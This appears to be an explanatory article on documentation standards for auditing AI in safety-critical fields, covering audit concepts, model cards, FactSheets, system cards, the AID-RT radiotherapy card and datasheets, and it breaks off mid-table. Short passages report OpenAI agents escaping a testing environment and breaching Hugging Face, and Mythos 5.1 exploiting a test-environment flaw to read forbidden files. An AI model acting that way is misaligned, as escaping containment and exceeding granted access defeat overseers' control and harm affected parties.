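# Documentation standards for AI systems in safety-critical domains and how they support auditability

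## What an audit needs from written records

The documentation of an AI system consists of written records of its purpose, data, design, tests, limits and later changes. Developers publish some of these records, such as model cards, which are short structured reports on trained models. They keep others in-house or share them only with a regulator or a customer. When an AI system reads scans, steers a vehicle or monitors patients, outsiders use the records to judge whether it is fit for the job. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026), a paper on automated compliance checks, describes documentation as the primary source of evidence in most regulatory audits of AI.

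### Criteria, evidence and findings

An audit checks a system, or the organisation that made it, against stated criteria. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) provides the standard vocabulary, and its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far it meets the criteria. Criteria are requirements, which may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the company's own policy. Evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that are relevant to the criteria and verifiable. Auditors compare the evidence with the criteria to reach a finding, which is that the organisation conforms or that it doesn't. Because auditors have limited time, they generally work from samples, and their confidence in a conclusion depends on how well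 they sampled.

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a hospital an alarm that reads patients' vital signs and warns nurses when a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company claims that the alarm catches 85% of cases, and the hospital's contract requires at least 80%. The contract's 80% minimum is the criterion, the company's test report is evidence, and "meets the requirement" would be a finding.

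Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, point out that a test yields observations under particular conditions, while an audit has to judge whether the evidence is good enough to support the conclusion and state the conclusion's limits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, divide the auditor's work into verification, which is checking whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which is measuring or analysing the properties of a system or a company. For example, checking the company's 85% figure is verification, while finding out how the alarm behaves on children, about whom the company has claimed nothing, is evaluation.

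What an auditor gets to see depends a good deal on who the auditor is. ISO sorts audits by party:

- An internal (first-party) audit is one that the company's own staff, or people acting for it, carry out.
- In a customer (second-party) audit, the hospital or its agent examines the supplier.
- A third-party assessment comes from an independent body, such as a certifier.

ISO also puts regulatory inspections under the third heading, but they differ from certification because an inspector typically has legal powers to demand records, whereas a certifier normally works under an agreement with the company. Independence can be a fairly modest requirement. Under a note in ISO's older vocabulary, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces in its entry *Audit*, auditors can show independence simply by having no responsibility for the activity they audit. Outsiders tend to want more.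 Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that external stakeholders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can check claims about a system using the records and access available. Verma and colleagues distinguish it from explainability. A model whose inner workings nobody can explain may still be auditable if its developers kept the data, logs and test results. Many don't. The same chapter describes developers who treat documentation as time-consuming and optional, in an industry with few rules about what they must record.

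### Why safety-critical industries kept records

A use is safety-critical if a failure can kill or injure people. The glossary entry *safety* from NIST, the US standards institute, also covers damage to property and the environment. The label applies to a function rather than a whole machine. *Safety Critical*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, classifies a car's anti-lock brake controller as safety-critical but not its infotainment system. NASA classifies software as safety-critical if, for example, it controls a hazardous function or detects and corrects a dangerous state. The agency requires that engineers be able to trace the classification to a hazard analysis, a study of what could go wrong.

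According to IEEE, a product's safety classification determines which standards apply and how much testing and independent verification the product needs. IEC 61508, the root standard for most sectors, has four safety integrity levels, each with a target range for the probability of a dangerous failure.

Targets like these explain much of the reliance on written records. Dangerous failures should be rare, and rare events seldom turn up in tests. If a machine runs for *n* hours without failing, and failures occur at a constant rate, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing a rate below one failure per million hours would take about three million hours without a failure. Few products get nearly that much testing, so engineers add evidence about how they built the product: requirements, hazard analyses, design reviews, and tests of each part.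 Some industries have them assemble this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Very little of this evidence is visible in the finished product.

The Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL, is the usual example of what happens when records are missing. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, with deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). *Therac-25 software development and design* describes a meeting at which AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they pressed him, he said he meant "2,700 hours of use". Even 2,700 hours of failure-free testing would have ruled out only failure rates above roughly one in 900 hours.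 The programmer left in 1986, and in a later lawsuit none of the AECL employees questioned could give any information about his education or experience. One lesson in *The Therac-25 Incidents* is that every company building safety-critical systems should have audit trails and procedures for analysing incidents, and should use them at the first hint of trouble.

### Following one claim back to its source

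Nobody can check the claim "this alarm catches 85% of cases" as it stands. Owotogbe and colleagues want a claim to state what is being assessed, the acceptance criterion and the conditions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending email. It calls a claim auditable only if the claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it (with a named writer for each), and the rule for deciding. All of this must be fixed before anyone reaches a verdict. For the sepsis alarm, the list is roughly as follows.

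| What must be on record | Why the 85% depends on it |
|---|---|
| The definition of a case, and who decided which patients had sepsis | A looser definition gives more cases and a different percentage |
| How early a warning must come to count as a catch | A warning an hour after the doctor noticed could otherwise count |
| The threshold, meaning the risk score at which the alarm sounds | A lower threshold catches more cases and raises more false alarms |
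| The number of false alarms on the same patients | An alarm that never stops ringing catches 100% |
| The number of cases in the test | 34 of 40 and 3,400 of 4,000 are both 85%, but the 95% intervals run from about 71% to 93% and from about 84% to 86% |
| Where and when the patients were in hospital, and whom the testers left out | Results from adult wards say little about children |
| The split between training and test patients | A model tends to score too well on patients it trained on |
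| The model version in the test and the version on the ward | The figure may belong to a different model |
| Who ran the test, who approved the release, and against what requirement | Someone may have set the requirement after seeing the result |

The auditor uses these records to work backwards from the claim in the brochure to a test report, and from the report to a list of patients, which the auditor can use to redo the count. The list leads to the dataset and the people who labelled it. The report also gives a model version, which the auditor compares with the one running in the hospital. The last record should be a release decision with a name, a date and a reason.

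Traceability is the ability to follow a requirement, dataset or model version through to its tests and its use in the field. It has to work in both directions. For example, if a company discovers that one annotator mislabelled data from a thousand patients, it needs to trace those labels forwards to every model trained on them and every hospital using one of those models.

Zhao and colleagues handle broken links in the evidence sensibly, by allowing a claim to be judged supported, contradicted or undecidable. In their teaching example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends, but for one email, the hour of server logs that should hold the approval was lost during a storage migration. The approval may have existed, so it would be wrong to call this a violation. The verdict for that email is undecidable, and the lost log is a separate record-keeping finding.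 Similarly, if the company has deleted its list of test patients, the auditor can't judge the alarm's 85% claim supported or contradicted, and should report the deletion. One unapproved email is enough to contradict a claim about every email, but the auditor needs the full count of patients, or a proper sample, to support or contradict the alarm's rate, because a single missed patient proves nothing about a rate.

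Who wrote the record also matters. In another step of the example, the agent's own log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four. A signature protects only the entries that are in the log. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which tamper-evident protection on the log that an agent's software kept about itself detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. For the sepsis alarm, the hospital's own diagnosis records could serve as the second log.

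### What testing recovers, and what only records preserve

An auditor who has the alarm and a fresh set of patients can do without some of the written records and measure miss rates, false alarms and differences between groups of patients directly. A new measurement is usually better evidence than an old report.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied what this kind of testing requires by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model's internals each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to the internals for estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. But access to the internals was decisive for detecting when a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its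 response to another. So outside testing works well for error rates, provided the answers come from the model on the inputs the auditor chose. The experiments did not include documentation or logs, which the paper mentions only as a possible extension, so they don't measure how much good records help an auditor.

No test can establish certain other facts about a system. Examples in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) include how people annotated the data, which legal and ethical reviews took place and what the developers did to reduce risks. Nobody can deduce these facts from the system's components, and they are very hard to reconstruct later, so the paper recommends recording them as the work proceeds.

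A tester could work out that the alarm sounds at a risk score of 0.6, but not that the team picked 0.6 because nurses in a pilot began ignoring the alarm at 0.5. A hospital with more nurses per patient might want the lower setting, but it would have to know the reason first. Testing would also not show that students rather than physicians labelled the cases, or that the team tried twenty versions and kept the one that scored best on the test patients. The 85% is probably too high as a result, because it is the best of twenty scores on the same patients.

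Auditors sometimes cannot test a system themselves. After OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. Under such terms, an investigation can hardly go beyond the records the company already holds.

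### Documentation is not transparency

Transparency means that people outside a company can see its documentation. Winecoff and Bogen note that people often confuse the two, although a company can document a system completely and release none of the records, and what it does release may omit details in its internal files.

Some of that gap is deliberate and reasonable. In the NIST draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) advise developers to leave private and proprietary information out of public documents, and expect those documents to be less comprehensive than the ones for regulators, customers or staff. The alarm's maker might hold two thousand pages and publish two. Someone who reads only those two pages learns almost nothing about whether the other records exist or are any good.

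Brundage and colleagues conclude that publication alone cannot justify trust in the most capable AI systems. Many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and readers of public material can rarely learn the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They propose that auditors see the confidential material and publish their conclusions. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and everyone else would get a summary or redacted version. The public would then have to trust the auditor instead of the company, which is presumably why they also require disclosure of financial ties between the two.

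An auditor's access to the file is also separate from access to the model. Owotogbe and colleagues use "black-box" for querying a system and observing its outputs, "white-box" for inspecting its internals, and "outside-the-box" for seeing the code, documentation, data and internal test results. Most of the items in the table above require outside-the-box access.

### Complete and accurate

An auditor can ask of any of these documents, public or confidential, whether it is complete (the developer has supplied everything the relevant standard requires) and whether it is accurate (what the developer wrote is true).

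A reviewer can check whether a document is complete by comparing it with the standard. Checking its accuracy takes far more work because it requires evidence from outside the document, such as the raw data, a repeat of the test or a record that somebody else kept. An accurate document can also become outdated. Amironesei and Dunietz list freshness as a quality separate from correctness, because a description that was true of one version of a model may be wrong about the next. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make parts of an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

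A document can be complete or accurate without being both. A developer who writes "we did not test this on children" is accurately reporting a gap in the evidence. AECL could have entered "2,700" in a box marked "hours of testing", and a reviewer who checked only for empty boxes would have had no reason to question the figure.

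## Model cards and system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a list of contents in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that is the usual starting point for judging whether a trained model's documentation is complete. They wanted developers to release every model with a one- or two-page card, because people were discovering systematic errors in commercial systems only after they were in use. Face recognition software, for example, turned out to make disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

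### The nine parts of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues wrote the template for many kinds of reader, from software developers to people affected by a model's decisions. The right-hand column below shows how it applies to an audit of the hypothetical sepsis alarm.

| Part | What goes in | What an auditor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address | Compares the version with the one running on the ward |
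| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses the developer rules out | Looks for hospitals using the alarm outside these limits, for example on children |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and surroundings that could change performance, and which of these the developer tested | Looks for anything the developer expected to matter but did not test |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision threshold and method of estimating uncertainty, with reasons | Compares the threshold with the alarm's actual setting, and asks whether the measures cover both missed cases and false alarms |
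| Evaluation data | Test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and any filtering | Obtains the data, repeats the test and finds out which patients the filtering removed |
| Training data | The same detail if possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups | Looks for patients who are also in the test data, and for groups with few examples |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals | Recounts the figures and compares the groups |
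| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on life and health, risks, and steps to reduce them | Asks for evidence of each step, such as the minutes of an outside review |
| Caveats and recommendations | Untested groups, further tests needed, advice to users | Checks whether anyone ran the further tests and whether users ever received the advice |

The factors section of a model card can reveal what the evaluation left out. In a sample card for a smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues list race, skin type, camera and lighting among the factors likely to affect performance, but they report results only for age and gender, because the public dataset of celebrity photos had no labels for the others. Someone who read only the results could easily assume that skin type made no difference.

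The training data part is weaker, because developers may give only basic details if the data is proprietary. The second sample card, for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, has a short description of proprietary data from forums such as Wikipedia. An auditor can't tell from such a description whether any test examples were also in the training data.

### Testing by subgroup

Mitchell and colleagues ask for results for single groups, such as women, and for combinations of groups, such as older women. Suppose the sepsis alarm's 85% figure comes from a test on 100 cases, 20 of them from the maternity ward.

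| Patients | Sepsis cases | Cases caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 85 | 85% | 77% to 91% |
| Maternity ward | 20 | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| Other wards | 80 | 73 | 91% | 83% to 96% |

The alarm misses 8 of the 20 maternity cases and 7 of the other 80, so maternity cases make up a fifth of the total but more than half of the misses. The average also depends on the mix of patients. At a women's hospital where half of the sepsis cases arise on the maternity ward, the same alarm would catch about 76% of cases, below the contract's 80% minimum.

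With only 20 cases, the 60% is a rough estimate, and the alarm could plausibly catch anywhere from two-fifths to three-quarters of maternity cases. A card that gave only "60%" would hide this uncertainty. The evidence for a gap between the two rates is still fairly strong, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 53 percentage points. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of sepsis cases, not the number of patients, and a developer could test the alarm on 4,000 maternity patients and still see only 20 with sepsis. The template includes a prompt for confidence intervals where possible but none for the number of cases in each group, which developers would do well to add.

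Combining characteristics quickly reduces the number of cases in each group. If the developer splits the maternity patients into two age bands of ten cases each and the alarm catches six in one band, the 95% interval for that band's detection rate is 31% to 83%. Testing many groups also produces false leads. Among twenty groups with no real differences, about one will look unusual at the 95% level by chance, so an auditor would like evidence that the developer named the groups before running the test.

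The choice of error measure can change which group looks worst. The smile detector missed real smiles more often in men than in women, but its false discovery rate (the share of reported smiles that were wrong) was much higher for older men than for any other group. A card for the sepsis alarm therefore needs to report both the catch rate and the false alarms for each group.

### Why a model's card does not describe the product

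The model is only one part of the alarm a hospital buys. Other software collects the vital signs, fills in missing readings, compares the model's score with a threshold and pages a nurse. If the model flags 85% of cases and the paging system delivers 90% of those warnings in time, nurses receive timely warnings for only 76.5% of cases. An accurate model card could omit this lower figure.

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) made the same point about AI services that customers use over the internet. A speech translation service may chain together one model that recognises words, another that translates them and a third that speaks the result. Such a system can be unsafe even when every component is safe, and engineers can sometimes build a safe system from unsafe components. The IBM researchers therefore proposed a document for the whole service. They based it on the supplier's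 declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states in writing that a product meets specified requirements, usually based on the manufacturer's own tests.

A FactSheet covers purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage. Lineage matters most to an auditor. Lineage records should show exactly which version was running on any past date, what data went into it, how often the supplier retrained it and what prompted each retraining. Suppliers may add test results to a FactSheet but not remove them, and any change to the service requires a new version of the document. These rules would stop a supplier from quietly deleting a bad result, but not from never including it.

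Arnold and colleagues also thought that suppliers should not choose their own metrics and test conditions, because they could pick flattering ones. But there were no standard AI tests to impose on them, and the proposal was voluntary and let suppliers withhold details for competitive reasons.

By 2020 the IBM team had written FactSheets for nearly two dozen models and had concluded that "one size does not fit all". Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, describe seven steps:

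1. Interview the people who will read the document.
2. Interview the people who know the facts.
3. Draft a template.
4. Try filling it in.
5. Have the staff responsible for each fact fill it in properly.
6. Test the result on readers.
7. Adapt the template for other audiences.

One published example is a model that detects objects in photos. A developer browsing a catalogue wants to know its inputs, outputs and accuracy. If a city used the model to sort residents' photos of damaged property, an ethics board would ask about privacy, and about whether crowded streets made photos from some neighbourhoods harder to read, so that richer areas got more repairs. The developer and the board would therefore need different FactSheets for the same model. Some FactSheets may exceed a hundred pages, while others give little more than a statement of purpose, inputs and outputs. This variation suits each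 reader, but it makes FactSheets from different suppliers hard to compare.

### System cards for large AI products

A system card covers a whole AI product, including the safeguards and other components around the model. The cards for the largest products have grown far beyond two pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is about 210 pages long.

Fable and Mythos have identical model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Fable is on general release, with safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. A card about the weights alone would be the same for both, so Anthropic states which configuration each test used. When the company tested the model on Anthropic's website, the safety instructions there measurably improved the model's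 handling of harmful requests.

Keeping track of configurations is evidently hard. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections where "Mythos" should have been "Fable". In the 5.1 card, the company describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. An auditor would have to ask which description applied to a given score.

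OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, which auditors should welcome. Nineteen days after publication, the company corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because someone had misconfigured the test. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on the model. Anyone who relies on the card therefore needs to record the date of the copy as well as its title. OpenAI ran its tests on challenging prompts without the product's outer safeguards, to measure the model's own behaviour, so the scores are not error rates for the product. One card may also depend on others. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, describes the safety measures as largely the same as those in two earlier cards.

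*Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, criticizes most system cards for still concentrating on the model. It notes that the risk from an assistant that searches a company's files may depend less on the model than on who has access to the document store and how long the system keeps temporary copies. The paper also found no record of fixed security or safety incidents in published cards. The newer cards partly address this. OpenAI describes the controls it introduced after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached.

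Red Hat's proposed Hazard-Aware System Card would have fixed places for a blueprint of the system and its components, a log of known hazards with the safeguard against each, and a list of the flaws fixed in the current version. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also propose public reference numbers for safety hazards, similar to the CVE numbers already used for security flaws.

In one invented example, users of a health chatbot get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The safety team numbers the hazard ASH-2025-0142, adjusts a second model that screens medical questions, and adds an instruction to refer such users to a medical professional. Version 1.3 of the chatbot's card lists the hazard, both changes and a link to an internal incident report. An auditor could use the card to trace the hazard to the changes, but would need the internal report to find out whether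 they worked. The auditor might also ask about version 1.1, because the change log skips from 1.0 to 1.2.

For now, each company would have to number its own hazards. The Red Hat paper concedes that this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion, and favors having a central body assign them.

### AID-RT: a card for radiotherapy

Radiotherapy departments use AI to outline tumours and organs on scans, predict radiation doses, and generate synthetic CT images from other scans. Barragán-Montero, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues (2026), in *AID-RT*, argue that general templates omit facts that determine whether such a model will work in a particular clinic. A model that performs well on one hospital's scans may do worse on another's because the scanner settings, image reconstruction or patient position differ.

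One model card came out of a 2023 workshop of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology. Sixteen specialists from 13 institutions worked through five rounds of review, settling disagreements by majority vote. They kept most vendors out until the fourth round so that clinicians and researchers could first decide what they wanted to know. The vendors then asked for less disclosure about model architecture and training data. The group made some architectural fields optional but kept others compulsory, including key scan settings and the loss function (the quantity that training tries to minimise).

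The finished card has 198 fields, of which 131 are compulsory. About 70% of the fields would suit any radiotherapy model, and the rest are specific to one of the three tasks. The fields fall into six sections:

- Card metadata covers the history of the document itself, so that a newly discovered limitation leaves a trace even if the model has not changed.
- The basic information section identifies the model, its scope, its regulatory clearance and its known limitations.
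- The technical section covers every step from input to usable output, because the group defines a "model" as the whole pipeline. Software that resizes a scan before the model sees it, or tidies an outline afterwards, belongs on the card.
- The training section includes scan settings, patient characteristics and the origin of the reference answers. Experts often outline the same organ differently, so developers must explain how they dealt with the disagreement.
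- The evaluation section can be repeated for each new dataset or hospital.
- A final section has room for ethical issues, a link to a risk analysis and plans for monitoring.

The repeatable evaluation section is the most useful addition for an audit. Before using a model, a clinic tests it on its own patients, which is called commissioning. The clinic can add its results to the card in the same format as the developer's, so readers can see whether the model performed as well on the clinic's patients as on the developer's data.

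For each measure of performance, the card must give the mean, range and standard deviation, and explain how the testers calculated it. These details matter because common measures can miss important errors. The Dice score, a standard measure for outlines, is twice the volume that two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes. If the expert's outline and the model's each enclose 100 cubic centimetres and share 95, the score is 2 × 95 / 200, or 0.95. The score would be the same whether the mismatch was a thin layer all the way round or a single lump extending into the spinal cord. The Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point on one outline lies from the other, would reveal the lump. AID-RT lists both measures and strongly recommends using at least two, but leaves the choice to whoever fills in the card.

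A completed AID-RT card can easily exceed ten pages, and the group has so far tried the digital version on only three illustrative examples. Products that combine several models are also awkward to document. Some outlining software, for example, chooses a model for each scan based on the part of the body. The group recommends a separate card for each model, but it is not obvious which card should cover the step that chooses between them. AID-RT is also not meant to replace regulatory documents, such as those for which the US Food and Drug Administration offers its own example card.

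### Comparing one card with another

Mitchell and colleagues described their list of sections as adaptable rather than exhaustive, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators. Critics' main complaint is that developers choose the wording, depth and tests, so a buyer with two cards often can't tell which model is better. Sidhpurwala and colleagues make the same complaint about system cards, whose sections, metrics and risk categories differ between companies. Even cards from the same company can be hard to compare. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores in its earlier cards with those in the latest ones, because its datasets, policies and grading methods have changed.

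Vague questions add to the problem. Barragán-Montero and colleagues cite an exercise in which six researchers independently scored ten radiotherapy papers against two medical reporting checklists, and agreed no more than they would have by chance. The checklists were for journal articles rather than model cards, but ambiguous or compound questions would cause the same problem in both.

Fixed fields, as in AID-RT, are probably the best of the proposed remedies. They require developers of similar products to address the same questions, including inconvenient ones. The radiotherapy society has already used the card in a course where students compared two outlining products. The drawbacks are that each domain needs its own version and that most AID-RT entries still contain free text.

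General templates could also cover more. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) draws 43 documentation requirements from ethics guidelines, existing templates and published cards. It finds that the original model card template covers 20 of them and FactSheets cover 24. It also finds that neither covers measures to make a model auditable, which seems harsh on FactSheets, since they include items on lineage. The paper recommends a more detailed, machine-readable structure. Whatever a template covers, developers often leave out a good deal of it in published cards.

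Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, tried to calculate how much documentation is enough. They extracted 217 possible fields from 240 popular AI projects and existing templates, and grouped the fields into eight modules. Each field's weight is the share of the 240 projects that report it. A module counts as sufficient once the weights of its completed fields add up to a threshold:

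threshold = (the module's share of everything the projects reported + its share of all 217 fields) ÷ 2 × the total weight of its fields

In the paper's example, the two shares are 0.18 and 0.14 and the total weight is 2.4, so the threshold is 0.384. Five completed fields with a combined weight of 0.40 are enough to pass, although they carry only a sixth of the module's weight.

This is a low bar, and the weights favour the fields that developers already report most often. A field that 200 of the 240 projects fill in has a weight of 0.83, while one that only 12 fill in has a weight of 0.05. In a separate sample of 80 projects, Yang and colleagues found little documentation of feedback channels or incident reporting. If the 240 projects have the same gaps, the scheme gives little credit for some of the information that a safety auditor most needs. The scheme's designers say that the weights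 do not measure importance and that their coverage figures record whether information is present, not how good the evidence is.

In a pilot, 23 practitioners compared original documents with restructured versions. They rated the restructured version quicker to understand in 58 of 62 judgements. But the order of the documents was fixed, and participants only stated a preference and were not tested on whether they chose the better model.

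Under the Red Hat proposal for machine-readable cards, software would fill in much of the card from the company's records as it built the product, and the company could automatically block a release if the card listed a hazard with no safeguard. Copying the version straight from the build records should also prevent errors like the Mythos and Fable labels. But a shared file format doesn't ensure that the numbers measure the same thing. Two sepsis alarms could both have "catch rate: 0.85" in the same field, with one counting only warnings that came six hours before the diagnosis and the other counting any warning, so a software ranking based on that field would be worthless.

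Comparing two products properly requires running the same test on both. Arnold and colleagues called for this in 2018 when they argued for standard metrics and test conditions, and AID-RT's repeatable evaluation section provides a place to record the results. A hospital that runs two outlining products on the same patients and checks them against the same expert outlines can compare the scores directly. Other hospitals would benefit only if it published the scores, and Barragán-Montero and colleagues expect many clinics and vendors to be unwilling to publish such results.

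## Datasheets and other records of datasets

A hospital that tests two products on the same patients needs to know who the patients were and where their labels came from. A model card usually covers this in a few lines. A datasheet describes the dataset at greater length by answering a fixed set of questions about how it was made, what it contains and which uses suit it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where even a capacitor comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. It recommends that dataset creators read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change the plan.

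### The seven groups of questions

The final version of *Datasheets for Datasets*, from 2021, has 57 questions in seven groups. Seven of the questions are "Any other comments?". The table shows one question from each group, applied to the training data for the hypothetical sepsis alarm.

| Group | Question | A fault the answer could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | "Who funded the creation of the dataset?" | A monitor manufacturer paid for the data and picked only hospitals that use its monitors |
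| Composition | "Is any information missing from individual instances?" | Patients whom no doctor suspected of sepsis have no blood test results, so the model can learn to detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease |
| Collection | "Over what timeframe was the data collected?" | The records predate a change in how the hospital diagnoses sepsis |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | "Was the 'raw' data saved" as well as the cleaned data? | The team filled in missing readings and kept no originals, so nobody can separate measured values from invented ones |
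| Uses | "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" | The makers ruled out children, and the developer built a children's alarm |
| Distribution | "Have any third parties imposed IP-based or other restrictions on the data"? | A hospital's contract stops outside auditors from seeing the records |
| Maintenance | "Is there an erratum?" | The makers corrected some labels after the developer had downloaded a copy |

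Gebru and colleagues tested early versions of the datasheet questions with product teams at two large US technology companies, then reworded them to discourage yes/no answers. Teams tended to avoid a separate section on legal and ethical issues, so the researchers spread those questions across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and instead asked for facts, such as whether people had consented. This probably suits auditors better too, since they want facts rather than the developer's own verdict.

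The 2020 text of the paper warns that a datasheet is not "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". Each answer in a datasheet is a claim that an auditor still has to check.

### The same patients in training and test data

Suppose a company trains a model to find tumours on lung scans. The dataset has 5,000 images, five from each of 1,000 patients. The developers randomly assign 4,000 images to training and the other 1,000 to testing, and the model classifies 90% of the test images correctly.

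They split the data by image instead of by patient, so the same patient can appear in both the training and test sets. The patient in a test image is new to the model only if that patient's other four images also landed in the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. So roughly 998 of the 1,000 test images show patients whose scans the model has already trained on.

A model can do well on such a test by recognising people. It may pick up the shape of someone's ribs, or a metal implant, and repeat the diagnosis from that patient's training images. If it recognises the patient in 60% of test images and gets all of those right, and gets 75% of the rest right, its score is

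0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 75% = 90%.

A hospital's new patients would all be strangers to the model, and its accuracy on them would be 75%.

The 90% score alone doesn't show that the split was faulty, because a better model could earn the same score in a sound test. The 95% interval, about 88% to 92%, accounts only for chance. Repeating the test with a new random split of the images would give about 90% again, since the new split would have the same fault. A lower score at another hospital would hint at the fault, but different scanners could also explain it.

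A datasheet can expose the leak through the answers to four questions about composition:

- What is an instance? A single image.
- How many are there of each type? 5,000 images and 1,000 patients.
- Does the dataset make relationships between instances explicit? Yes, each file name contains a patient number.
- Are there recommended splits? Yes, 80/20, at random, by image.

The counts show that patients have several images each, and the description of the split shows that nothing kept a patient's images together, so some patients may be in both the training and test sets. To check, the auditor obtains the lists of files in each set and uses the patient numbers to count the patients who appear in both. If there are any, the developers need to put all of each patient's images in one set, retrain the model and test it again.

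The dataset's makers could easily answer the same questions truthfully and still hide the problem, for example by writing "5,000 images" and "a random 80/20 split." The question about splits concerns the split they recommend, but a developer may have made a different one, so the file lists are better evidence than the datasheet. If someone removed the patient numbers to protect privacy, the auditor may have no way to check.

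### Stand-in labels and mismatched populations

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that guided the allocation of health care. Its developers wanted to predict how much care people needed, but they trained it on how much people's care had cost. Health systems had historically spent too little on Black patients, so the algorithm systematically underestimated how ill they were. Testing the predictions against recorded costs would not have revealed the error, because those costs reflected the same underspending. The relevant datasheet question is "Is there a label or target associated with each instance?" An accurate answer, "cost of care", would let anyone who compared it with the intended use see that the developers had substituted cost for need.

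Alderman and colleagues also mention an algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury that did worse for women because of a sex imbalance in its training data. A datasheet should give each subgroup's share of the data, so that an auditor can compare it with the patients the hospital treats. If the test data has the same imbalance, the overall score can hide the gap in performance between subgroups, as it did for the sepsis alarm's maternity cases.

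### STANDING Together

Alderman and colleagues set out the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, which more than 350 people from 58 countries helped to shape. Of these, 18 are for people who compile health datasets and 11 are for people who build or test products with those datasets.

Several recommendations address the faults described above. The summary of a dataset should give the number of individuals and explain how to distinguish them, particularly if some have several records, so a count such as "5,000 images" would no longer be enough. Compilers should also say who chose the labels and flag any that are proxies for something else. They should report differences in measurement between groups. Pulse oximeters, for example, can overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, so a sepsis alarm that relies on those readings could miss deterioration in these patients even if the dataset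 includes many of them.

Product developers should name the groups at risk before testing, report results for each group, and explain any mismatch between the dataset's purpose and the product's intended use. They should also supply dataset documentation good enough to audit. The recommendations are not pass-or-fail requirements. A developer who can't meet one should say so, explain why, and treat the gap as a possible source of harm.

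The programme published its first version, *Recommendations for Diversity, Inclusivity, and Generalisability in Artificial Intelligence Health Technologies*, in October 2023, and the full paper followed in December 2024. A year later, Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, reported that the UK and Australian medical device regulators and the UK's Medical Research Council had acknowledged the recommendations. Laws and Cockburn still described the recommendations as best-practice guidance, and said that developers lacked tools for applying them. Laws co-wrote the recommendations, so the article probably doesn't understate their uptake. Regulators and funders could make the recommendations compulsory.

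### Rival formats

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) contrasts the general-purpose datasheet with data statements for language data and dataset nutrition labels, two formats introduced in the same year as datasheets. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (Heinke, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares datasheets with nutrition labels and three later formats.

| Format | What it adds to a datasheet |
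|---|---|
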